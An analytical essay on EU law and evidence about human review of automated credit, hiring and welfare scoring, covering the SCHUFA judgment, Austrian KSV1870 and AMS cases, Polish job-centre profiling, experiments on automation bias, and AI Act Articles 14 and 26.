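This changes the role of the bank's staff in the analysis. When lawyers ask whether Marta's refusal was solely automated, they look at what Jonas did. When they ask the same about her score, his conduct matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank draws on it, because the scoring company's computer calculated the score without him. If he confirms everything, the bank draws on the score very strongly, and his nominal review does not help the scoring company. Even a real review may not help, because Jonas could read every file carefully and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

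Companies had apparently not expected this. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, reports that they had understood a final human step to keep credit decisions outside Article 22, even when those decisions relied heavily on an automated score. Noguera also writes that a bank employee made the final decision on OQ's loan. No such employee appears in the judgment, and the Court's reasoning does not depend on whether there was one.

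The Court did not decide whether the lender's refusal was *also* a decision under Article 22, and mentioned the possibility only as an assumption. It did not examine how any bank used the scores, since it took the Wiesbaden court's findings as given. It also relied partly on the involvement of three parties, because one company knew how the score was produced and another refused the loan. Priya's employer does its own ranking, so she would not have to go between two companies for an explanation. But the risk of circumvention is the same, because the employer could also call its ranking a preparatory act.

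### How strongly is "strongly"?

The obvious criticism of the judgment is that "draws strongly" is vague. Suppose three banks buy the same score. The first refuses everyone below a threshold. The second has an officer read the payslips of people with low scores, and the officer refuses 60% of these applicants. The third feeds the score into a model with twenty other factors. The score clearly counts as a decision at the first bank and may well not at the third. It is unclear whether it does at the second.

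In the English version of the judgment, the score plays "a determining role" in one paragraph, but in the Court's final answer the lender "draws strongly" on it, which sounds weaker. German was the language of the case, and the German version uses *maßgeblich*, which means something close to "decisive", in both places. That suggests a higher threshold than "draws strongly" does, and would probably exclude the third bank.

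A refusal rate does not quite measure whether the score settles the outcome. People with low scores often have other problems, such as a low income, so a bank that refuses 95% of them might have refused most of them without the score. A better test is to change the score, leave everything else in the file as it is, and see whether the outcome changes. A bank could try this on old applications, but the credit agency could not because it does not have the files.

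A second, related criticism is that the judgment places duties on a company that may not know what its customers do with its product. The agency performs the same calculation for all three banks, but whether the calculation was lawful depends on what each bank later does with the result. An Austrian credit agency made this complaint in a case that reached the country's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026). It asked whether it owed someone an explanation just because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some point" have contributed to an automated decision.

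A credit agency sells scores to help businesses decide whom to contract with. It can use its own contracts with those businesses to ask how they use the scores or to limit that use, while the person who is refused can do neither. This doesn't make the threshold any clearer, but it is a good reason for the agency to bear the uncertainty, since it shouldn't benefit from choosing not to ask.

In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth held that if a business pays for a scoring agency's services, there is a rebuttable presumption that the score decisively influenced its decision. Payment doesn't prove this, since a business can pay for a score and still give it little weight. But businesses seldom buy information they intend to ignore, and the presumption puts the burden of proof on the side that can obtain the evidence.

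The Verwaltungsgerichtshof has been stricter with people who ask how they were scored. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's score, and its system could automatically refuse payment by instalments or on invoice if a score was too low. Two years later the man asked the agency to explain how it had scored him. A lower court ruled in his favour because the score was, in general, a decisive factor for the agency's customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that ruling aside in June 2026. It held that the mere possibility of a decision based on the score was not enough, and that the lower court had not established that anyone had taken a specific decision about the man, let alone that the score had shaped it.

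For the right to an explanation, the Austrian answer to Binns and Veale's question about potential and actual effects is that only actual effects count. This is reasonable for a person who was never refused anything, but less so for a shopper who sees only "payment in advance" at the checkout and doesn't know that a score was behind it, because the explanation might be how the shopper finds out. Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles the shopper to ask an agency who received their data and then question the shop, but this is slow. The man in this case still had no final answer five years after his first request.

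A court could apply both the Bayreuth presumption and the Austrian rule by first requiring a specific refusal and then presuming that the score was decisive for it. In practice, the two have opposing effects, because the presumption spares people from having to prove what happened inside a company, while the Austrian rule makes some of them prove it before they get any help.

### Does German law authorise the scores?

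Once a score counts as a solely automated decision, the agency needs an exception. It usually has to rely on authorisation by law, because it rarely has a contract with the person it scores and few people have explicitly consented.

According to the Wiesbaden court, the only candidate in Germany was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. At the time of the judgment, it allowed businesses to use a score when deciding on a contract if the data were demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method and were not only addresses. It also limited which unpaid debts an agency could count. A debt qualified if, for example, a final court judgment had established it or the debtor had expressly acknowledged it. An uncontested debt also qualified after at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks old, and a warning that the agency might take it into account.

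The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough, because the section regulated the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU left the decision to the Wiesbaden court, but made clear that without a valid basis in national law, SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of the prohibition.

The CJEU also requires an authorising law to give people the right to have a person intervene, to put their side and to contest the result. Section 31 dealt with the quality of the data and the method, and gave none of these rights. Unless another provision gave them, section 31 would seem to fail as an authorising law even if "use" included calculation.

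A legislature also cannot solve the problem simply by declaring scoring lawful, because the agency must still justify its processing under the ordinary rules. The CJEU held that when the agency relies on its legitimate interests, national law may not set in advance the balance between those interests and the person's rights.

### The KSV1870 decision

In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), had to apply SCHUFA to both a credit agency that produced a score and an energy supplier that used it. A man had used a service to arrange his electricity and gas contracts, and on 17 October 2023 it applied in his name to the supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. Within one minute, he received an email welcoming him as a new customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. Between the two emails, the supplier's system had fetched his score from the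 credit agency KSV1870. By his account it was 403, on a scale where lower is better. Judging by a letter from the supplier, its system refused anyone with a score of 400 or more.

People did look at his case later. KSV1870 treated a remark in one of his letters as a request for correction, checked the score by hand and gave him a better one. The supplier offered him a contract on different terms in January 2024, but by then he had signed with a competitor on worse terms than those he had originally applied for.

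The Datenschutzbehörde found that both companies had made solely automated decisions. Nobody could have checked the application, queried a database, decided and written an email in one minute. KSV1870 argued that it merely passed on information and had no say in whether the supplier accepted a customer. SCHUFA had made the same argument, and it failed for the same reason. KSV1870 also pointed out that it had calculated the score some weeks before the CJEU's judgment, but the authority answered that the CJEU's reading of EU law applies to earlier events too.

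Only one of the two companies qualified for an exception. KSV1870 had no contract with the man and no consent from him, and the trade law it cited did not authorise automated decisions, so it had breached Article 22. The supplier could rely on the exception for decisions necessary to enter into a contract. It received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. The authority estimated that checking even 6,000 by hand, at half an hour each, would take 3,000 hours, or the work of about 18 full-time employees, and considered it unreasonable to expect this of the company.

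That calculation is open to question because it compares full automation with a manual check of every application. Applicants who are accepted don't need protection, so staff would only have to review refusals. If one application in ten fails the credit check, there would be 600 refusals a month. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 300 hours, or fewer than two full-time employees. The authority may still have been right that two extra employees are too many for this supplier, but that is a much closer question than whether 18 are.

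Priya's employer could also use the argument from volume. Reading 10,000 applications for half an hour each takes 5,000 hours, and an employment contract is a contract like any other. If large numbers are enough to make automation "necessary", the prohibition is weakest where a system rejects the most people. Those people would still have some protection, because a company that relies on this exception must offer human intervention to those who ask. The 7,000 would therefore be better off than if Priya's presence took the whole process outside Article 22. But the authority accepted that people can use this right only after a refusal, which may be too late to help them. The energy customer had already made other arrangements by the time he got human intervention.

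Somewhat oddly, the supplier could lawfully automate its refusal using a score that the agency could not lawfully produce for that purpose. Neither company had told the man about the automated decision or explained it, and the authority gave them four weeks to provide an explanation that an average person would understand. There was also enforcement on this point outside Austria. In the same month, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI (2025), reported that a company had accepted a fine over its handling of automated decisions.

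noyb (2025), the Austrian privacy organisation that represented the man, announced the decision as a ban on unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870. The ban itself is narrower. It covers only this man's data, and only scores that feed into automated decisions without his consent, so KSV1870's other scores would need further complaints or a broader order. noyb also noted that the decision was not final and that it expected the companies to appeal.

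### When caseworkers have the last word

In the dispute over Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), the same organisation produced the scores and employed the people who were supposed to decide, whereas credit agencies and lenders are separate companies. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) connect this case to SCHUFA in *Automated Administrative Decisions*.

From 2016 the AMS developed a statistical system to estimate a jobseeker's chances of being in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. The court file in the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) lists its inputs: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health limitations, caring duties, occupation, previous career, the regional job market and how long the person had been registered. The system then put each jobseeker in a group with high, medium or low chances. Most of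 the support was to go to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's news report *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Someone with a low estimate could therefore be denied a place on an expensive training course.

Caseworkers were to have the final say. AMS guidelines told them to treat the estimate as a starting point for a conversation with the jobseeker, and to record it if the jobseeker disagreed with their assessment. They could consider factors the system did not, including motivation, debts, addiction and housing. The AMS also trained them not to accept the estimate without question. On paper, these arrangements included most of what the Dutch and Spanish authorities look for in a reviewer.

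In August 2020 the Datenschutzbehörde prohibited the system from 1 January 2021, the day its use was to become compulsory, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It accepted that the internal guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers, but considered that the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody outside the AMS could enforce them. It also argued that consultations had become so short that caseworkers might routinely adopt the estimate.

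The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that the decision was not solely automated because binding guidelines left it to the caseworkers. If caseworkers copied the estimate in practice, the AMS would have failed to supervise them, but that was a separate question from whether the system was lawful. On this view, written instructions can take a system outside Article 22 before anyone knows whether staff will follow them.

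The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the CJEU's ruling in SCHUFA and overturned the lower court's decision two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It was not enough that caseworkers made the final decision, because the lender in SCHUFA did too. The separation between an automated estimate and a human decision may be purely formal. Even if training ensured that caseworkers would not simply copy the estimate, this showed only that they did not rely on it *solely*. The estimate could still be the decisive factor in which group a jobseeker was assigned to.

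The Austrian ruling goes further than the rule against nominal review. Under the Working Party's guidelines, a decision falls outside Article 22 if a caseworker has real influence over it. That may well still be true under the ruling, but Article 22 can still cover the estimate as a separate decision. The ruling also resolves, at least in Austria, the question that SCHUFA left open for Priya's employer, since the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the CJEU's reasoning to a single organisation without difficulty.

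The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not decide whether the estimate was decisive. It sent the case back to the lower court, which had not investigated which other factors caseworkers would consider, how much these would count or exactly how caseworkers were to use the estimate. If the estimate turned out to be decisive, the AMS would need a law that authorised it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted that the AMS had a sufficient basis for processing the data in general, including health data, but saw nothing in the AMS's own statute that met the stricter requirements of Article 22. It left open whether another legal provision might meet them.

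More than five years after the ban, the Federal Administrative Court annulled it again, this time permanently. VOL.AT quotes AMS head Johannes Kopf as saying the ruling certified that the service had acted lawfully. The annulment alone does not show that caseworkers would have been free of the estimate's influence, since the court could also have annulled the ban because the AMS had an adequate legal basis. The system had also never gone into compulsory use, so any finding about the estimate's weight would have been partly a prediction of how caseworkers would behave.

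The AMS will not bring the system back. It had to delete the data and the development work in the autumn of 2020, and lost almost all of the about €2.5 million it had invested. Kopf said too much time had passed, and that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations used then.

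## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The Austrian courts could only predict how caseworkers would treat a computer's estimate. A large experiment and a Polish system that ran for five years give a better idea of what reviewers do. Reviewers in the experiment often rejected the software's advice and those in Poland almost never did, but neither group reliably caught its errors.

### Choosing between applicants

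Jonas and Priya have close counterparts in an experiment by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy choose whom to lend to or hire.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, each received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and then decided how much to pay back. Professionals acting as employers earned more if the person they hired had completed many sums, and those acting as lenders earned more if their borrower had repaid a lot. Every choice therefore had a measurable result, whereas a real bank can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

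The researchers trained two kinds of software on these results. The "generic" system used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" system did without gender and nationality. (This doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since income can partly stand in for gender, but it removes the direct effect.)

Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third had no software, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one. The software graded the applicants overall and on the characteristics it used. The researchers told participants how their system worked, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

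The warning did not make participants trust the fair system more; they followed the two systems equally often. Even when the software graded one applicant far above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the software recommended.

| Average result | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: sums completed |
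|---|---|---|
| Chosen without software | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with the generic system | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the generic system | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Chosen with the fair system | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the fair system | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Without software, the professionals did no better than chance, and having it did not improve their choices. Lenders with the generic system would have scored about 10 points more per loan by following it. That figure may be too high, because the researchers trained and tested the software on the same 528 people. Still, the results give no evidence that reviewers followed the good advice and rejected the bad.

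The reviewers did not filter out the discrimination either. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time over a man who was otherwise alike. With the fair system this preference disappeared, although German participants remained biased against Italians. The generic system pushed choices towards men and Germans, and Italian applicants did worse as a result.

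Its effect on women is less clear. In their summary, the researchers describe a new bias against women. In the detailed analysis, however, they find this bias among male participants and report that, overall, men were simply less disadvantaged than before.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output and overlook evidence against it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a computer's advice even when following it would give better results. This contrast seems a little oversimplified, since the generic system still influenced participants enough to hurt Italian applicants.

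Participants' own preferences also shaped their choices, with or without software. The report cites a 2023 study by Selten and colleagues in which police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. If reviewers generally work like this, they will catch only the errors they would not have made themselves. For example, a lender who prefers German applicants would be unlikely to notice that the system does too.

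The experiment has an important limit, because participants saw only characteristics that the generic system had also used. They had no payslips to check for errors such as a misplaced comma. In later interviews, professionals said they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment gave them no chance to show this. It is therefore a good test of how Jonas performs when he glances at a score on a screen, but a weaker test of how he performs when he has the whole file.

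A minor result was that participants who said they had relied on the software were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they had not. Participants with the generic system also rated it as fair as the others rated theirs. A bank that asks its reviewers whether they exercise independent judgment will therefore learn very little, and a court should probably give their answers little weight as proof.

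The best-known finding from this project is that reviewers put their company's interests before fairness. It comes from interviews with 13 volunteers and workshops with seven people, not from the experiment with 1,411 participants. One interviewee said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is, but the volunteers described a pressure that was missing from the experiment, where no participant's employer was watching.

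### Why Polish clerks almost never disagreed

Participants in the experiment risked a few euros at most by rejecting the software's advice, but clerks in Polish job centres had more to lose. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used a scoring system to divide unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, the system used 24 pieces of data to sort unemployed people into three groups. Some of the data, such as age, gender and disability, came from registration. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk matched the person's answers to options on a list. The first group, 2% to 5% of the unemployed, needed little attention. The second, about two thirds, could apply for many kinds of support. The third, around 30%, faced serious difficulties such as chronic illness or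 addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

Clerks could accept the result or change it. Early statistics suggest that they changed just under one in 100.

Clerks accepted over 99% of the software's results. That proves little by itself, but in this case there is other evidence against the software. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to end up in the third group.

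Niklas explains that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider a result in detail and feared repercussions if someone later questioned a change. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adds other reasons in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Clerks had too little training and no clear guidance on when to override a result, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

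The rate may somewhat understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk who wanted a different outcome could have picked a different answer from the list during the interview, and the result would then be recorded as accepted. The system ended because of a court ruling rather than the clerks' review. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have laid down in law which data the tool could use, and the government abolished the scoring.

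Older research on automation bias looked for its causes mainly in reviewers' psychology. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony of installing a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then asking the operator to check it. In 2023, a study of 27 radiologists found that those at every level of experience read mammograms significantly less accurately when an AI system made a wrong suggestion.

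*How Context Matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, identifies four kinds of factors outside the clerks' own minds that shaped their oversight, relating to policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. The right remedy depends on the cause. Training may help if Jonas confirms everything because computers impress him, but a course on automation bias will achieve very little if he does it because his manager dislikes changes.

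Agreement is high in Spain, as it is in Poland. An audit of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that Spanish police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS suggests that when people rely this heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

### Two minutes per file

Time is the easiest of these pressures to calculate. If the bank gives Jonas 200 refusals to check in a seven-hour day and he takes no breaks, he has 2.1 minutes for each. In that time he has to open and read the file, compare it with the software's result and record his decision.

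Disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing. Suppose Jonas needs ten extra minutes to change a result, because he has to check a document and write down his reasons. Each change then takes up time he could have spent on almost five other files. If he changes ten refusals in a day, he has only 1.6 minutes left for the ordinary check of each file. This gives him a reason to confirm more results, even if his manager never tells him to. Volume targets can create the same incentive, as they did for staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

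The bank would need five people instead of one to give every file ten minutes. It could instead have Jonas concentrate on the doubtful cases. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, offers some support for this, concluding from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. But someone has to identify those cases. The EDPS warns against assuming that software will recognise unusual cases and hand them over, and Marta's refusal may look entirely routine.

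Even with enough time, a reviewer may not stay attentive. If one refusal in 100 is wrong, Jonas will see about two wrong ones among the 200 he reviews each day. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, so a more accurate system can make reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain.

### How an explanation can mislead the reviewer

Jonas might not do better if the software explained its results. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

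An explanation usually draws on the same data as the result. Suppose Jonas, the reviewer, reads that the system marked Marta's loan application for refusal because she has a temporary contract. That may accurately explain her low score. A careful lender might give the same reason, so Jonas may feel that he has checked the refusal when he has only read the reason for it. The explanation leaves out the permanent contract she signed last week because the software never had it.

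In the JRC experiment, the grades for each characteristic were a form of explanation, so participants with the generic system could see an applicant lose marks for being Italian. Gaudeul and colleagues found that, despite the warning, the nationality grades pushed participants' choices towards Germans, even after controlling for the applicants' actual characteristics. Showing reviewers a discriminatory factor is evidently not enough to make them correct for it.

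Explanations sometimes help. The EDPS cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, but also research by Bansal and colleagues (2021) suggesting that explanations can increase overreliance. The effect probably depends largely on whether the explanation gives the reviewer something to check. If the software lists an unpaid debt of €900 from March as the reason, Jonas can look for proof of payment. If the reason is "low financial stability", he can only agree or disagree.

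### Where review has helped

Some studies have found that people improve on the software. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, compared lists of job candidates produced by recruiters, by AI and by the two together. The recruiters' lists were more gender-fair than the AI's, and more deliberation made them fairer. Combining the two gave the fairest lists, and it helped when recruiters looked through the recommended candidates before searching for others themselves.

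Unlike Priya, these recruiters could search for candidates the software had not recommended. But the study measured gender fairness, so it does not show that they would have spotted a mistake about an individual candidate.

In child welfare, staff use a risk score to help decide which cases to pursue. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study in which staff who could consider additional information and override the score achieved better results. This was more feasible where they had training and experience in deciding without the system.

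Unlike the JRC's participants, the recruiters could look beyond the software's list, and the child welfare staff could use information that their software lacked. These advantages make the positive results believable, but hard to apply to a reviewer who sees only a score. As time passes, fewer reviewers will have worked without the system. Jonas may have assessed loans before the bank bought its software, but whoever replaces him in ten years may never have assessed one without it.

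VoxDev's *AI in hiring* (2025) reports gender and racial bias in recommendations from five leading language models, based on a large randomised experiment. It recommends human oversight as part of the remedy, but the experiment did not test the people who would oversee the models.

This kind of bias is also hard to spot in a single file. If software takes a few points off every application from one group, each refusal may look reasonable by itself. Reviewers like Jonas would have to compare many refusals to notice the pattern, and they don't normally do that.

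### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, disputes the view that an imperfect reviewer is better than none. He surveyed 41 policy documents and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make faulty or controversial systems seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the person in charge. The systems then face less scrutiny, although nobody has fixed them.

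IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes. Many of the doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to do so.

Green also argues that oversight policies let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term for the human operator's resulting position, the "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver.

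The reviewer may not feel responsible either. The JRC report cites a 2024 study by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people do not necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm. So the bank can blame Jonas, and Jonas can blame the software, without either having to do anything about Marta's loan.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then need a chance to review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval. Under this rule, the Polish ministry would have had to show before 2014 that clerks could correct wrong results despite their caseloads. A trial in a few job centres might well have shown that they hardly ever did.

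The studies in which review helped are weaker evidence against Green's argument than they seem. He asks for evidence that a particular arrangement works, and an agency could submit this kind of study.

In a second reply, described by the EDPS, Laux (2023) would keep human overseers but design institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail or have the wrong motives. Several people would share decisions, supervisory roles would rotate, courts could hold overseers to account, and institutions would disclose whether the oversight was genuine or symbolic. Laux also wants organisations to justify their systems, so the two replies largely agree on this point.

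The more serious difficulty is that approval in advance and review of individual cases serve different purposes. An approval body can find out that a system is right 98% of the time, but it can't know about Marta's new contract. If she is among the other 2%, she needs somebody to look at her case. Officials can also approve a system as carelessly as Jonas confirms a refusal. Green writes about governments, but a private bank has no comparable public approval process for its lending software, and the bank itself writes the impact assessment required by the GDPR.

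Green is nevertheless right that organisations using a human reviewer to justify a risky system should have to show that the reviewer catches errors. The bank can still give Marta access to a person even where the evidence for this is poor, as long as it does not treat that person as a substitute for a sound system.

### What might make review work

The EDPS similarly says, in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until it is fixed. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. It builds on the 2025 report, which draws on four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, including that the overseer has suitable intentions. Many of the checklist's items resemble the legal criteria for real involvement,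 but the evidence behind them varies a good deal.

One measure the EDPS describes is letting operators stop the whole system, without fear of reprisals, when they suspect a systemic problem. This would make up for a weakness of case-by-case review. If Jonas notices that the software treats paid-off debts as unpaid, he can correct the files on his own desk, but only stopping the system protects applicants whose files go to his colleagues or that nobody reviews. The EDPS cites no test of this measure. The Polish experience gives some reason to doubt that it would work, because clerks who were afraid to change one person's result would probably not have stopped the system for everyone.

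The checklist also calls for a maximum workload per shift, without giving a number. The evidence for such a limit is indirect. The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure could make automation bias worse, and the recruiters in the Copenhagen study produced fairer lists when they deliberated more. These findings are a good reason for the bank to give Jonas more than 2.1 minutes, but they don't show whether he needs five or twenty.

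Planted errors have a longer practical history. In airport security, Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed them. The EDPS says this keeps screeners attentive, but gives no figures.

The method may work less well for loans, because good lenders can disagree about whether a refusal was right, whereas a bag either contains a weapon or doesn't. The bank would have to use only clear mistakes, such as counting someone else's debt against the applicant. The EDPS also mentions research showing that letting people see a system fail during training can reduce automation bias. This is more direct evidence than the EDPS offers for most of its other proposals.

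The checklist gives 10% as an example of the share of logs to sample. Suppose 200 of the bank's 10,000 refusals are wrong. A random 10% sample would contain about 20 of them, which is enough to reveal a problem if the auditor recognises them as errors. The other 180 people benefit only if the bank finds the cause and reopens their cases. The EDPS warns that sampling happens after the harm and can miss problems in small groups. If the refusals include 100 people from a small group, ten of them wrongly refused, a random 10% sample has about a one in three chance of missing all ten. The bank would have to sample such groups more heavily.

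Finally, the EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact. If two reviewers each miss half of the errors independently, together they miss only a quarter. But two colleagues who see the same score, work to the same targets and share the same preferences will tend to miss the same errors. In one version the EDPS describes, neither reviewer knows the other's decision. This prevents one decision from influencing the other, but it doesn't remove the other reasons the reviewers might agree.

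The EDPS gives no results for either version when used for automated decisions about people. Uber also had two reviewers, and the Amsterdam ruling on its case suggests that having more than one reviewer is not enough by itself.

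## Whose interests must human oversight serve?

A reviewer can be good at catching errors and still catch mainly the ones that cost the employer money. Suppose Marta's bank earns €500 on an €8,000 loan if the customer repays it, and loses €4,500 if the customer doesn't. Lending then pays only if an applicant is at least 90% likely to repay, so the bank has good reason to refuse someone with an 85% chance. A mistaken approval also costs it nine times as much as a mistaken refusal. If both are equally common and Jonas has an hour to spare, the bank gains most by having him recheck approvals. Marta needs him to recheck refusals. (Their interests sometimes coincide, since a loan that the borrower can't afford harms both sides.)

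The GDPR only partly settles whose interests Jonas should serve. Article 22(3) lists human intervention among the measures that safeguard "the data subject's rights and freedoms and legitimate interests". A person who reviews a solely automated refusal at Marta's request is therefore there to protect her interests. The regulation states no such purpose for a review *before* the decision, where the legal test is whether the reviewer had real influence. Jonas could have real influence and use it only for the bank. He might overturn a refusal whenever he thinks the bank is losing a profitable customer, and let the other refusals stand however unfairly the software treated the applicants.

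Levitina (2024) points out in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that putting a person into the process does not by itself ensure that anyone considers the data subject's interests. Data subjects have to rely on whichever reviewer the controller provides and cannot influence the quality of the review.

### The AI Act's answer

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, explicitly requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. A simple rule that refuses everyone below a threshold may not count as AI, in which case only the GDPR applies.

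The bank's profits are not on that list, which is good for Marta, but the list doesn't fully cover her interests either, because nobody has a fundamental right to a loan. If the software marked her down for her nationality, her right to non-discrimination is at stake. If it only missed the permanent contract she signed last week, she would have to argue that an outdated picture of her finances infringes her right to data protection. That argument is reasonable, but an overseer looking for threats to fundamental rights might not think of it.

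Most of Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops the system and places it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its context and how autonomously it works. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For Jonas, a built-in measure might be a screen that blocks him from confirming a refusal until he has opened the file, and a measure for the deployer to carry out might be a limit on his daily caseload.

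As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must also enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt.

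Jonas must be *able* to do all of these things. Article 14 gives him the means to reverse Marta's refusal, but its only guidance on when he should do so is its general aim.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, the rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these areas can do a great deal of damage. Both checkers can also be employees of the deployer and work towards the same targets.

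### An overseer who answers to the deployer

The deployer, here the bank, also has duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It remains free to organise its own resources when carrying out the measures the provider has specified. The bank therefore chooses Jonas, sets his targets and decides whether to promote him. Neither article expressly protects him from being penalised for an override, or requires anyone outside the bank to take part.

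EU law provides this kind of protection for another role, the data protection officer, who advises an organisation and monitors its compliance. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, the officer takes no instructions on how to perform these tasks, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. Data subjects can also contact the officer directly. Levitina suggests that deployers could ask this officer for a second opinion, and that safeguards against retaliation could support staff who challenge automated decisions.

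Giving every reviewer an officer's full independence would go too far, because a bank must be able to discipline someone who approves every application without reading it. Forbidding penalties for any override that the reviewer can justify from the file would be enough. This would protect Jonas when he helps Marta and still leave the bank in charge of its lending.

The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the AI Act. Article 26 does not require it to tell the people the system has already assessed. For banks, complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty, although those rules exist largely to keep banks well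 run and solvent.

Affected people do have a right to know about the system. Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of the systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which covers lending and hiring, must inform people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Levitina notes that this duty goes beyond the GDPR's information duties for solely automated decisions, because it applies even if a person decides and is not limited to data subjects.

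Levitina worries that deployers could escape the duty to tell people about the system, because a listed system is not high-risk if it has no material influence on the decision and poses no significant risk. But under Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so neither Marta's bank nor Priya's employer could use this exemption for software that scores individuals. Being told about the system still gives Marta no part in overseeing it. She can't choose or brief the overseer, or see what he did, though Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation afterwards.

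### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change Articles 14 or 26.

| High-risk AI systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as lending and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
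| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

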